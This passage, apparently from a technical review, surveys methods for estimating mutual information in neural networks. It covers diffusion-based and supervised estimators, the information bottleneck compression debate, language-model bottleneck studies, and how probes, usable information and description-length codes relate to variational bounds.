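I(X;Y) = (1/2ε) ∫ E_A[ ‖v_A(x_t, t, x_0) − v_B(x_t, t, x_0)‖² ] dt,

where ε sets the noise level and x_0 is the starting point. MINDE's formula is approximate, while this one is exact if the networks learn the drifts exactly.

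Neither method has a partition term or a cap at log K, and neither requires choosing a simple family of distributions. Both assume that the networks learn the scores or drifts accurately, which takes more data and computation than training a critic. The formulas use squared differences, which are never negative, so when X and Y are independent, any disagreement between the two learned functions adds to the estimate. These errors accumulate over all coordinates and noise levels.

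### A network trained on known answers

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) treat estimation as ordinary supervised learning. Their network takes a whole dataset of pairs as input and outputs an estimate of the mutual information. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, built from 16 families of distributions and many invertible transformations of them. Each dataset had between 10 and 500 pairs, and the variables had between 2 and 32 dimensions.

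Training minimises the squared error, so the ideal output for a dataset D is E[I | D], the average mutual information of the training distributions that could have produced D, weighted by how likely each was to produce it. A second version predicts quantiles. For the 90% quantile, for example, its loss penalises predictions that are too low nine times as heavily as those that are too high. Two such quantiles give an interval without further training, and Gritsai and colleagues found these intervals more reliable than those from bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on resampled data.

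The test data for MIST included seven families of distributions that were absent from training. On average, MIST needed about half as many samples as the next best estimator. It also ran orders of magnitude faster than other neural methods because it doesn't need retraining for each dataset.

MIST cannot tell real distributions from the decoys used to prove the impossibility theorem either. Its estimate is a compromise that depends on how common each kind of distribution was in training. It therefore adds the assumption that new data resemble the synthetic collection, and Gritsai and colleagues say they trade theoretical guarantees for flexibility. This is a serious limitation for interpretability, since a layer often has hundreds of units and its activations may look nothing like the 16 families. Gritsai and colleagues suggest using normalizing flows to build training sets that resemble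 a particular kind of data.

### Compression before estimation

A layer of 512 units may use only a few directions to encode a concept. *Approximating Mutual Information of High-Dimensional Variables Using Learned Representations* (Gowri et al., 2024) takes advantage of this with a method called Latent-MI. According to Gritsai and colleagues, a network is trained to compress the data while losing as little mutual information as possible, and Kraskov's nearest-neighbour estimator is then applied to the compressed data.

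By the data-processing inequality, compressing X and Y separately cannot increase the mutual information between them, so an exact estimate from the compressed variables could not exceed the true value. The method assumes that the dependence has few dimensions and that the compressor keeps them. The second assumption is risky because a compressor that aims to preserve most of the variation in an activation vector may keep information about an image's background and discard a faint direction that encodes the concept. Abdelaleem and colleagues raise this objection to compressing each variable on its own, and argue for learning both compressions together, guided by the dependence between them.

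A separable critic already does that, because it trains the two networks that compress X and Y together. Abdelaleem and colleagues keep this standard design and add a procedure that determines when to stop training, corrects for sample size and reports failure when the correction appears unreliable.

### When to stop and which value to report

As a critic memorises its training pairs, the training estimate keeps rising, while the held-out estimate peaks and then falls. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training at the peak and report the training estimate from that epoch, not the held-out one.

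This goes against the usual practice of reporting held-out results. Their reason is that a critic tuned on one sample will, on average, score lower on a second sample than a critic tuned on that second sample, so the held-out estimate is too low if the critic is close to ideal. In their synthetic tests, the training estimate at the peak was closer to the truth. But the argument shows only that the held-out value is lower than the training value, and the truth could lie between them or outside them. Reporting the training value therefore gives up the lower bound, so someone who only wants to show that a layer holds some information about a concept has good reason to keep the held-out value.

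For the estimator itself, they recommend starting with InfoNCE. If it levels off near the logarithm of the batch size, or if SMILE gives a very different answer, they switch to SMILE with a probabilistic critic. In such a critic, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over short vectors and draws one from it at random. Training minimises

L = D_X + D_Y − β Î(U;V),

where U and V are the random short vectors, Î is any of the usual estimates, and D_X and D_Y measure how far the output distributions are from a standard Gaussian. Abdelaleem and colleagues set β to 512, so the penalties are weak. They still discourage the networks from shrinking the noise to nothing, which is what memorising individual pairs would require.

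The estimators differ at high mutual information. On 500-dimensional data with a true value of 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of its batch size (128). Ordinary SMILE badly overestimated the value as the sample grew, while SMILE with the probabilistic critic stayed close to 8 bits once it had a few hundred samples. The tests covered values up to about 10 bits.

### Extrapolating to unlimited data

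The next step is to measure how the estimate depends on sample size. Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, train a critic on each part and average the estimates for each γ. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, these averages lie on a straight line in γ, and extending the line to γ = 0 gives the value for unlimited data. For example, if the average estimate were 3.8 bits for the full dataset, 3.6 for halves and 3.4 for thirds, the extrapolated value would be 4.0 bits.

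To check that the line is straight, they fit the curve a₂γ² + a₁γ + a₀ and require |a₂/a₁| to be at most 0.1. If the ratio is larger, they drop the smallest subsets and fit again. If too few sizes remain, they report that the estimate is unreliable. They also increase the length of the critic's short vectors until the estimate stops rising.

The main test used the 500-dimensional vectors for which Kraskov's estimator had given an estimate of at most 2.8 of the 4 bits. Two fixed random networks had generated these vectors from ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables. The table gives the results in bits, along with those of other methods on the same task. One of these methods, f-DIME (Letizia et al., 2024), trains a critic on a variational objective and then averages the learned log density ratio, without a partition term.

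| Method | 256 pairs | 16,384 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with extrapolation | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| f-DIME, best version | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.05 |
| Latent-MI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE, conditional version | failed | 131 |
| MINDE, joint version | failed | 412 |

Recovering 4 bits from 256 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors is impressive, but it doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because 4 bits is 2.8 nats and the limit for 256 pairs is 16 nats. The obstacle was the number of dimensions, and the data's low-dimensional structure removed it. The procedure assumes that structure, so the task favours the procedure. The rival methods might also have done better with more tuning. MINDE's values are still striking, and they are consistent with how errors in its two scores accumulate.

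The error bars are less trustworthy than the estimates. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate of 3.7 ± 0.1 is below the true value by three times its stated error. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute this to the fixed batch size, which stops the critic from learning fine detail. The same procedure applied to f-DIME, with the same number of pairs, gave 3.51 ± 0.06. Abdelaleem and colleagues count this as a bias that the procedure detected, but the line was nearly straight, and the error was apparent only because the true value was known. With 256 pairs, f-DIME gave 1.14 bits and passed the curvature test, but a plot showed that the line ran above the points for the smallest subsets, so they added a check for that pattern.

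A weak critic can also go undetected. On a benchmark that winds two three-dimensional variables into spirals, the true mutual information is 1.02 nats. A critic with hidden layers of 16 units gave an estimate of 0.69 ± 0.04, and the procedure raised no warning. Widening the layers to 256 units brought the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05. Extrapolation corrects for limited data, but not for structure the critic can't represent. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which in practice means repeating the whole procedure with a larger critic.

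### How many dimensions carry the dependence

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested where the approach fails by spreading the information over more hidden pairs, while keeping the vectors at 500 dimensions and the total at 4 bits. With 100 hidden pairs, the estimate captured only part of the 4 bits, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, it remained far too low at the same sample size, however many dimensions the critic's short vectors had.

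Spreading the information makes each piece harder to see. Ten pairs carry 0.4 bits each, with a correlation of 0.65. Five hundred pairs carry 0.008 bits each, with a correlation of 0.11, which is easy to confuse with chance correlations in a finite sample. For a Gaussian version of the problem with K hidden pairs of correlation ρ, the smallest sample that can reveal any dependence is about

N = K(1 − ρ)² / (2ρ²).

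This formula gives one or two samples for 10 pairs, about 550 for 100 pairs and about 18,000 for 500 pairs. When each pair carries little information, the number of samples needed grows roughly as K²/I. An accurate estimate takes many more samples than detection. The formula gives a theoretical minimum for Gaussian data, but in the experiments, nonzero estimates began to appear near that minimum.

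A concept with a few labels should be a favourable case, because the dependence has to pass through a handful of classes. The closest test used handwritten digits. X was a randomly rotated and scaled image, and Y was a different image of the same digit under a layer of random noise. Both had 784 pixels, and they shared only the digit. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues treat log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits as the true value. Strictly, it is an upper bound, because heavy noise can hide the digit in some images, so the estimate may be closer to the truth than it appears. A kink in the extrapolation plot suggested that the method would underestimate with fewer than about 4,000 pairs. They attribute the need for more pairs to the shape of the data, which falls into ten separate clusters instead of varying smoothly.

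They also paired colour photographs of the same class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared a critic trained from scratch with one built on a frozen, pretrained image network. With the frozen network, the estimates hardly depended on the number of samples and settled near 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100, where the ceilings are 3.3 and 6.6 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the low CIFAR-100 figure to the similarity of many of its 100 classes, and treat both plateaus as upper limits on what an estimate could reach. The data-processing inequality suggests they are lower limits instead, because a frozen network can only discard information about a photograph, so two photographs share at least as much information as their frozen representations do.

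## Information about the input in deterministic networks

Many studies estimate I(X;Z), the information a layer holds about its whole input, instead of I(Z;C). Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activation vector. In such a network, I(X;Z) is usually either infinite or a constant set by the size of the dataset. This is a property of I(X;Z) itself, so a better estimator cannot fix it.

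### A layer with one unit

Let X be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let a one-unit layer copy it, so that Z = X. The first decimal place of Z narrows X down to one of ten equal intervals, which gives ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats of information about X. Each further decimal place adds another 2.30 nats, and the number of decimal places is unlimited, so I(X;Z) is infinite. It is also infinite if Z = X/10.

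Now suppose that X can take only 4,096 distinct values, all equally likely, as in a finite dataset. Z then identifies which value the layer received, and I(X;Z) is ln 4,096 = 8.32 nats for any weights that keep the values distinct. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that almost all weights do so when the activation function is strictly increasing, like tanh. This holds even in narrow layers, because arbitrarily fine differences in activation can encode the input. (ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative number, can merge inputs and lose information.)

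To get a finite number that varies, researchers divide Z into bins or add random noise to it. Both remove fine detail, and the answer depends on how much they remove. The table gives I(X;Z) in nats for the one-unit layer, with noise spread evenly over an interval of the stated width:

| Measurement | Z = X | Z = X/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, continuous X | infinite | infinite |
| Exact, 4,096 distinct inputs | 8.32 | 8.32 |
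| Continuous X, bins of width 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Continuous X, bins of width 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Continuous X, noise of width 0.1 | 2.35 | 0.50 |
| Continuous X, noise of width 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.35 |

The two columns differ only in scale. A network that computed X/10 and then multiplied it by ten in the next layer would compute the same function as one that copied X from the start, but the measured information would be different. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) makes this point with Gaussian noise. It also shows that the data-processing inequality fails when the noise exists only in the measurement, because noise added to one layer never reaches the next. With noise of width 0.1, the measured information would rise from 0.50 nats in the X/10 layer to 2.35 nats in the next.

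### The compression dispute

These conventions became controversial because of the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps what the input reveals about the label and discards the rest. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this theory on small tanh networks that sorted 4,096 equally likely binary patterns into two classes. They divided each unit's output into 30 bins and calculated how much information each layer held about the input and the label.

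The information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the training data, and the information about the input fell during the much longer phase that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches. They believed compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

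The calculation covered all 4,096 input patterns, so it had no sampling error. But without binning the activations, the information about the input would have stayed at 8.32 nats (12 bits) as long as each pattern produced a distinct activation.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. The information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies tanh. Small weights keep the outputs near zero, in a few central bins. Larger weights spread them over more bins, and very large weights push nearly all of them into the two outermost bins, close to −1 and 1. With 30 bins and a standard Gaussian input, the binned information is about 1.8 nats for a weight of 0.1, 3.4 for a weight of 1, 1.4 for 10 and 0.8 for 100. The exact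 information is infinite in every case. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the binned information in a tanh unit can rise and then fall. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading into new bins as the weights grow.

The choice of bins mattered as much as the activation function. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in each unit's input instead of its output, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. When they binned at full machine precision, the information about the input stayed at 12 bits in most layers, and only the last and smallest layers lost information, near the end of training.

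Experiments did not support the claims that randomness in the training updates causes compression or that compression causes good generalisation. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes this randomness, compressed just as much. Some tanh networks compressed but still overfitted, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing. In a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, but it did so while the network was learning the task, and the total information about the input did not fall.

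In their original paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that exact mutual information cannot distinguish a simple function from a complicated one, and proposed adding a little noise to fix this. Saxe and colleagues object that the networks contained neither noise nor bins, so it is unclear why robustness to either should affect generalisation. They accept that the binned value could still be a useful measure of something.

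Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, which makes I(X;Z) finite and dependent on the weights. Small amounts of noise did little harm to accuracy. A digit classifier made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 86 with 0.2. A later review by Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), stresses that this approach differs from adding noise only for the measurement.

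In the noisy version of the original tanh network, the information about the input fell. This compression coincided with clustering, in which activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. A constraint on the weights that prevented tight clusters also removed nearly all of the compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear network and in a small network with leaky ReLU units, neither of which saturates. Saturation is therefore not the only cause of clustering, which corrects part of Saxe and colleagues' explanation.

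In a deterministic network, the binned information about the input is the entropy of the bins that the activations occupy. It falls when activations gather in fewer bins, so it measures clustering at the scale of the bins. It fails to measure this clustering in wide layers. In a convolutional digit classifier, two bins per unit were enough to give nearly every one of 10,000 images its own combination of bins, so the value stayed near ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats in all layers throughout training.

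*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by the 2017 paper's first author, credits Goldfeld and colleagues with clarifying the geometry of compression. It also cites evidence that the initial weights affect whether compression comes early or late in training. Clustering explains the evidence best. The original experiment detected a real change in the networks, but the layers had not lost information about their input, and the link to generalisation is weak.

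### Raising the estimate without adding information

Methods such as Deep InfoMax train an encoder to increase an estimate of the mutual information between an image and its representation. If the encoder is invertible throughout training, the exact mutual information stays the same. A variational bound on it can still rise, because the encoder can rearrange the information into a form that the critic can use more easily.

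The same can happen with information about a concept. In the earlier example, two random coordinates a and b are each +1 or −1, and a concept C records whether they match. Logistic regression cannot predict C from (a, b). If an encoder outputs (a, ab), the second coordinate gives C, and logistic regression is always right. The change is invertible, so the information about C is 0.693 nats both before and after.

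If the critic's score for each label is a linear function of the code, its best Donsker-Varadhan bound is zero for (a, b) and almost 0.693 nats for (a, ab). An encoder trained with this critic could therefore raise the bound from zero to nearly the maximum by switching from (a, b) to (a, ab), which adds no information. Switching back would make the code useless to a linear classifier, even though it would contain the same information.

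The benefit to the classifier depends on the critic. A critic with a hidden layer can reach nearly 0.693 nats with either code, so training with it does not favor the code that suits a linear classifier. A rise in the bound during training therefore does not prove that the representation has gained information or become more useful.

### Autoencoders with noise in the definition

In *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, Hu and Príncipe (2026) accept that dependence cannot be measured in a noise-free network. They study autoencoders, which compress an input X into a few features and rebuild the input from them. They add Gaussian noise of variance v to the features and measure how strongly the noisy features Z′ depend on X.

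Their measure is not mutual information in nats. It is the average density ratio over joint pairs,

E_joint[r] = ∫∫ p(x,z′)² / (p(x) p(z′)) dx dz′.

This equals 1 when X and Z′ are independent, and its logarithm is at least the mutual information. One network turns x into a list of nonnegative numbers, another does the same for z′, and the inner product of the two lists approximates the density ratio. Training needs no shuffled pairs, and the learning curves were smoother than MINE's.

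For a one-dimensional feature of a two-dimensional toy dataset, the measure fell from 520 at noise level v = 10⁻⁷ to 28.8 at 10⁻⁴ and 1.85 at 10⁻¹. For handwritten digits it was 28.9 at v = 10⁻⁴. The two values at 10⁻⁴ nearly match because, when a feature fills the range from 0 to 1 and the noise is small, the measure is about 0.28/√v whatever the data are, which gives 28.2 at that noise level. Hu and Príncipe also observe that the value seems to depend mainly on the noise level and the number of features.

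The reported estimate of mutual information with Z′ hardly changes when the noise-free feature replaces X. The two values should be identical for any deterministic encoder, because Z′ depends on X only through that feature. Their agreement is a good check on the estimator, but it is not evidence that the features are good. MINE did less well on this check, with estimates of 1.85 and 2.09 nats for the two pairs on digits.

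The right noise level remains unsettled. For the reconstruction, Hu and Príncipe derive the best noise variance from the autoencoder's error. For the features, they rely on experiments, which point to a value between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, but they also suggest that the intrinsic value could be around 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹. Under the formula above, the measure would be 28 at 10⁻⁴ and about 8,900 at 10⁻⁹.

### Language models

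Text is discrete, so the information a language model's layer holds about its input is finite, but it can still be the same at every layer and every stage of training. For a collection of 10,000 different passages, I(X;Z) is 9.21 nats whenever all the passages produce different activations. Recent information-bottleneck studies of language models therefore compute other quantities.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use a soft form of binning:

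1. Scale each activation vector to length one, which discards its magnitude.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions and spread one unit of probability over them, with more going to the closest.
3. Average these probabilities over all positions in the text, and compute the entropy of the result as a fraction of its maximum, ln 100.
4. Repeat this for the positions that share a label, and subtract the average entropy within labels from the overall entropy.
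5. Average over the layers.

For "input information", the label is the current token (a word or part of one) or a sequence of up to four tokens ending there. For "output information", the label is the token or tokens that follow. Input information therefore measures how much the direction of an activation depends on a short stretch of text, at a chosen resolution. It does not measure information about the whole context.

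In OLMo2 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, input and output information both rose at first. The input information then fell while the output information held steady at the single-token level. The 1B version did not settle into the same pattern. Across 47 models, the ratio of output to input information had a rank correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changed the values but kept the two phases. Conklin and colleagues say their estimates are meant for comparisons on the same data, not as true entropies.

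These regularities are informative, but the measurements don't establish that the models approach "optimal compression". Conklin and colleagues treat equal information about the input and the output as the optimum, because a representation cannot hold more information about the output than about the input. That bound holds when the input is the entire context, but it may not hold when the input label is only the current token, because the activation can also contain information from earlier words that helps predict the next one. In that case, a ratio near 1 does not show that the representation is near a limit.

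In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) use MINE to compare models that read text in both directions, such as RoBERTa, with models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2. They fine-tune each model on a task, then train a small network on each layer's activations. The network's objective is a weighted sum of the estimated information about the input and about the label, and the weight shifts gradually from the input to the label. They also scale the estimates by the layer's effective dimension, which measures how many directions carry substantial variance. The scaled score can change under an invertible change of Z.

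The bidirectional models had higher scores for both input and label, and usually performed better on the tasks. The reported phases of expansion and compression are weak evidence about the language models, because the training schedule first rewards information about the input and then gradually stops rewarding it. Kowsher and colleagues also prove that a bidirectional representation holds at least as much information as a unidirectional one, but only for the case where the bidirectional representation is the unidirectional one plus a backward one. The proof does not apply to RoBERTa and GPT-2, because RoBERTa's representation does not contain GPT-2's.

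### Why a labelled concept is different

The problem also affects interpretability research on concepts. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score, and propose tracking how much information the representations share with the input during training. They expect vectors to preserve more of the input than scores do. But a single continuous score can hold infinite information about a continuous input, so any finite difference between the two designs depends on the measurement's resolution.

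Replacing the input with a labelled concept C removes this difficulty. I(Z;C) cannot exceed H(C), so it is finite for any concept with finitely many classes, even if Z is continuous and the network has no noise. In the one-unit example, suppose C indicates whether X is above 0.5. Then I(Z;C) is ln 2 (about 0.693) nats for both Z = X and Z = X/10, with no bin width or noise level to choose.

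## Usable information and probes as the rival measure

Choosing a labelled concept C makes I(Z;C) finite, but in many networks its exact value is the same at every layer. Some researchers conclude that even a perfect estimator would measure the wrong quantity. They want to know how easily a classifier can extract the concept from a layer, so they use probes, which are classifiers trained to predict the concept from frozen activations.

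### The data-processing objection

The data-processing inequality implies that a layer's activations Z cannot hold more information about a concept C than the input X does. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations determine the input, so I(Z;C) equals I(X;C) at every layer, even when the network's weights are random. Exact mutual information therefore cannot show that training taught such a network anything about C.

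Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument for language. They studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the other words. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions, since an exact coincidence between real-valued vectors is vanishingly unlikely. BERT is then invertible, and for a sentence S,

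I(S;C) ≥ I(BERT(S);C) ≥ I(BERT⁻¹(BERT(S));C) = I(S;C).

The two ends are the same, so all the terms are equal, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language, such as how much the context helps identify a word's part of speech, but nothing about BERT.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a similar assumption holds for transformers that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2. They treat the vector at the last word as a function of the model's weights. If the activation function is smooth enough, the vectors for two different prompts are equal either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. The first case is impossible because some weights give the two prompts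 different vectors. Random initial weights therefore give all prompts distinct vectors with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two prompts had the same vector.

The objection is strongest for whole layers of a language model. It is weaker for image classifiers, which may lose information with depth because ReLU units can map different inputs to the same output. It is also weaker for the vector at a single word in a language model's early layers, which may lack information about the rest of the sentence.

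Where the objection applies, it changes the meaning of published estimates. For example, suppose the original, unlearned and retrained networks in Jeon and colleagues' unlearning test all keep every image distinct. They would then hold the same true information about the forgotten images, and the exact index would be zero divided by zero. Any measured differences between the networks would reflect how easily the critic could use their features.

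### Estimates for eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much information a multilingual version of BERT contains about a word's part of speech and its dependency label, which gives the word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

They compared BERT with two codes that ignore context. FastText gives each word a fixed vector built partly from its pieces, and a one-hot code gives each word an arbitrary index. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the label remained.

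| Concept and language | Label entropy | With BERT | With fastText | With one-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Part of speech, Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

On parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In the other six, BERT appeared to hold less information than fastText, which is impossible for the exact quantities if BERT's vector identifies the word. On dependency labels, BERT did better in every language, with the largest gain, 0.55 bits, in English. Pimentel and colleagues consider this gain modest because it is only 12% of the label's entropy, but it is more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves.

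The two context-free codes show most clearly that the probes were measuring how easy a code was to learn from limited data, not exact mutual information. Both codes identify the word, so in principle they hold the same information about its label. But in Tamil, with only 6,329 training words, the probe left 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label with one code and 1.57 with the other. Pimentel and colleagues therefore asked researchers to define "ease of extraction" precisely.

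### Information that a given predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) supplied one definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. First choose a family of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the labels, with or without access to Z. Let H_V(C) be the lowest average log loss that the family can achieve without Z, and H_V(C|Z) the lowest it can achieve with Z. The usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

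I_V(Z→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z).

The family must include predictors that ignore Z, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals I(Z;C). A smaller family that can still match the label frequencies gives at most I(Z;C), as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes for linear probes. The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because predicting C from Z may be much easier than predicting Z from C.

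The earlier example, in which C records whether two random ±1 coordinates a and b match, shows how much usable information depends on the family. A linear classifier computes a score w₁a + w₂b + k. The margin is this score if the coordinates match and its negative if they differ, so a positive margin favours the right label. The margins for the four combinations of a and b add up to zero whatever the weights are. The log loss is a convex function of the margin, so its average is at least its value at zero, which is ln 2. Giving each label a probability of one half already achieves this loss, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero.

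A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute |a + b|, which is 2 when the coordinates match and 0 when they differ. The score 5(|a + b| − 1) gives every input a margin of 5 and a log loss of 0.007. The usable information is then 0.686 nats, and it approaches the full 0.693 as the multiplier grows.

| What the layer stores | Linear classifiers | Small networks | All predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
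| a and b | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| a and ab | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A copy of C that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Processing can create usable information, as replacing b with ab shows, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. An ordinary text classifier, however, can use only the plain text.

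Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Suppose that every log probability lies between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error of an estimate from N examples is at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where R measures how well the family can fit random noise. With 10,000 examples, B = 5 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.27 nats. R is small for simple families but can be large for deep networks. As with MINE's consistency theorem, training must also find the best predictor for the sample. This result does not conflict with the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved, because it guarantees an estimate of usable information, not of mutual information.

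The measure can also be computed for a single example, as the log probability of the correct label with Z minus its log probability without Z. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses language models as the predictors, notes that this value can be negative when a predictor would have done better by ignoring the input.

### Counting the effort as well as the result

Two probes can reach the same loss even if one needed far more data or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this effort by treating probing as data compression. A sender has the activation vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe q, sending the label c of a vector z would take −log₂ q(c|z) bits. The receiver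 has no such probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to learn it.

Their online code counts it indirectly:

1. Send the first labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. Have the sender and receiver train identical probes on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe to encode the next block, then return to step 2 until no labels remain.

Suppose there are 10,000 binary labels, with both values equally likely. If a probe on one layer predicts perfectly after training on 100 examples, the code takes about 100 bits. If a probe on another layer does no better than chance until it has trained on 5,000 examples and then predicts perfectly, the code takes about 5,000 bits, although both probes end with the same accuracy. A second method, the variational code, transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for those that need little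 precision. The two methods led to similar conclusions.

Voita and Titov tested whether code length could separate a trained network from an untrained one. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a copy with random weights above the word embeddings:

| Representation | Accuracy on parts of speech | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 91.3% | 462 |
| First layer, random weights | 95.7% | 294 |
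| First layer, trained | 97.8% | 192 |

The trained layer was only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the random one, but the random layer's code was 53% longer. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In a separate experiment, the random seed changed which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

The average code length per label is at least H(C|Z), so the amount by which it falls below H(C) is, on average, another lower bound on I(Z;C). The total code length grows without limit as labels are added, so comparisons need to use the same labelled examples. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a model of time series.

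### A probe is a normalised critic

Probes and neural estimators of mutual information are mathematically closer than the dispute suggests. Take any probe q(c|z) and define a critic by

T(z,c) = log( q(c|z) / p(c) ).

In a shuffled pair, z and c are independent, so the partition term is

E_shuffled[exp(T)] = E_z[ Σ_c p(c) · q(c|z)/p(c) ] = E_z[ Σ_c q(c|z) ] = 1,

because the probe's probabilities add up to one for every z. The logarithm of the partition term is zero, and the Donsker-Varadhan bound becomes

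E_joint[log q(c|z)] − E[log p(c)] = H(C) − (cross-entropy of the probe).

Pimentel and colleagues used this bound. For the noisy bit, a probe that assigns probability 0.73 to the displayed value reaches 0.280 nats, the same as the earlier critic with scores of ±0.5.

The conversion also works in the other direction. For any critic T, let m(z) = Σ_c p(c) exp T(z,c), and define the probe q(c|z) = p(c) exp T(z,c) / m(z). The two bounds are then

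- critic: E_joint[T] − log E_z[m(z)]
- probe: E_joint[T] − E_z[log m(z)]

Turning a critic into a probe never lowers the bound, and can raise it a great deal, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the noisy bit, adding 1 to the best critic's scores when Z is 0 and subtracting 1 when Z is 1 would lower its Donsker-Varadhan value to −0.066 nats, but the corresponding probe would still reach 0.368 nats.

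A probe also avoids the main source of MINE's variance and upward bias, because it has no partition term to estimate. There is little reason to prefer an unnormalised critic for a concept with a few labels.

If the probe must come from a family V that can match the label frequencies, the best possible bound is H(C) − H_V(C|Z), which is the usable information for V. A restricted critic therefore measures a form of usable information. Training with the Donsker-Varadhan bound can give a lower value than the usable information for the corresponding probes, because the critic's scores may not be normalised.

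The two camps disagree about how to interpret the shortfall. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, which in the present notation is

cross-entropy = H(C) − I(Z;C) + E_z[ D(p(c|z) ‖ q(c|z)) ].

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. When estimating mutual information, this term is an error to reduce with a larger probe, but usable information includes it because it reflects how hard the layer's code is for the chosen predictors to use. I(Z;C) is the same for all whole layers that keep all inputs distinct, so apart from sampling error, all differences between their scores come from this last term.

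### Why probe scores often peak in the middle layers

Linear probes often score highest on a middle layer, which seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) explain this in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* by treating the probe as a critic. A linear probe underestimates the true information by less when a layer makes the classes easier to separate, so its estimate can rise with depth even if the true information does not.

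They extend the idea to fine-tuning, where retraining all the layers above layer i to predict the concept amounts to using those layers as a large critic for layer i. Fine-tuning and linear probing then maximise the same kind of bound, with critics of different capacity.

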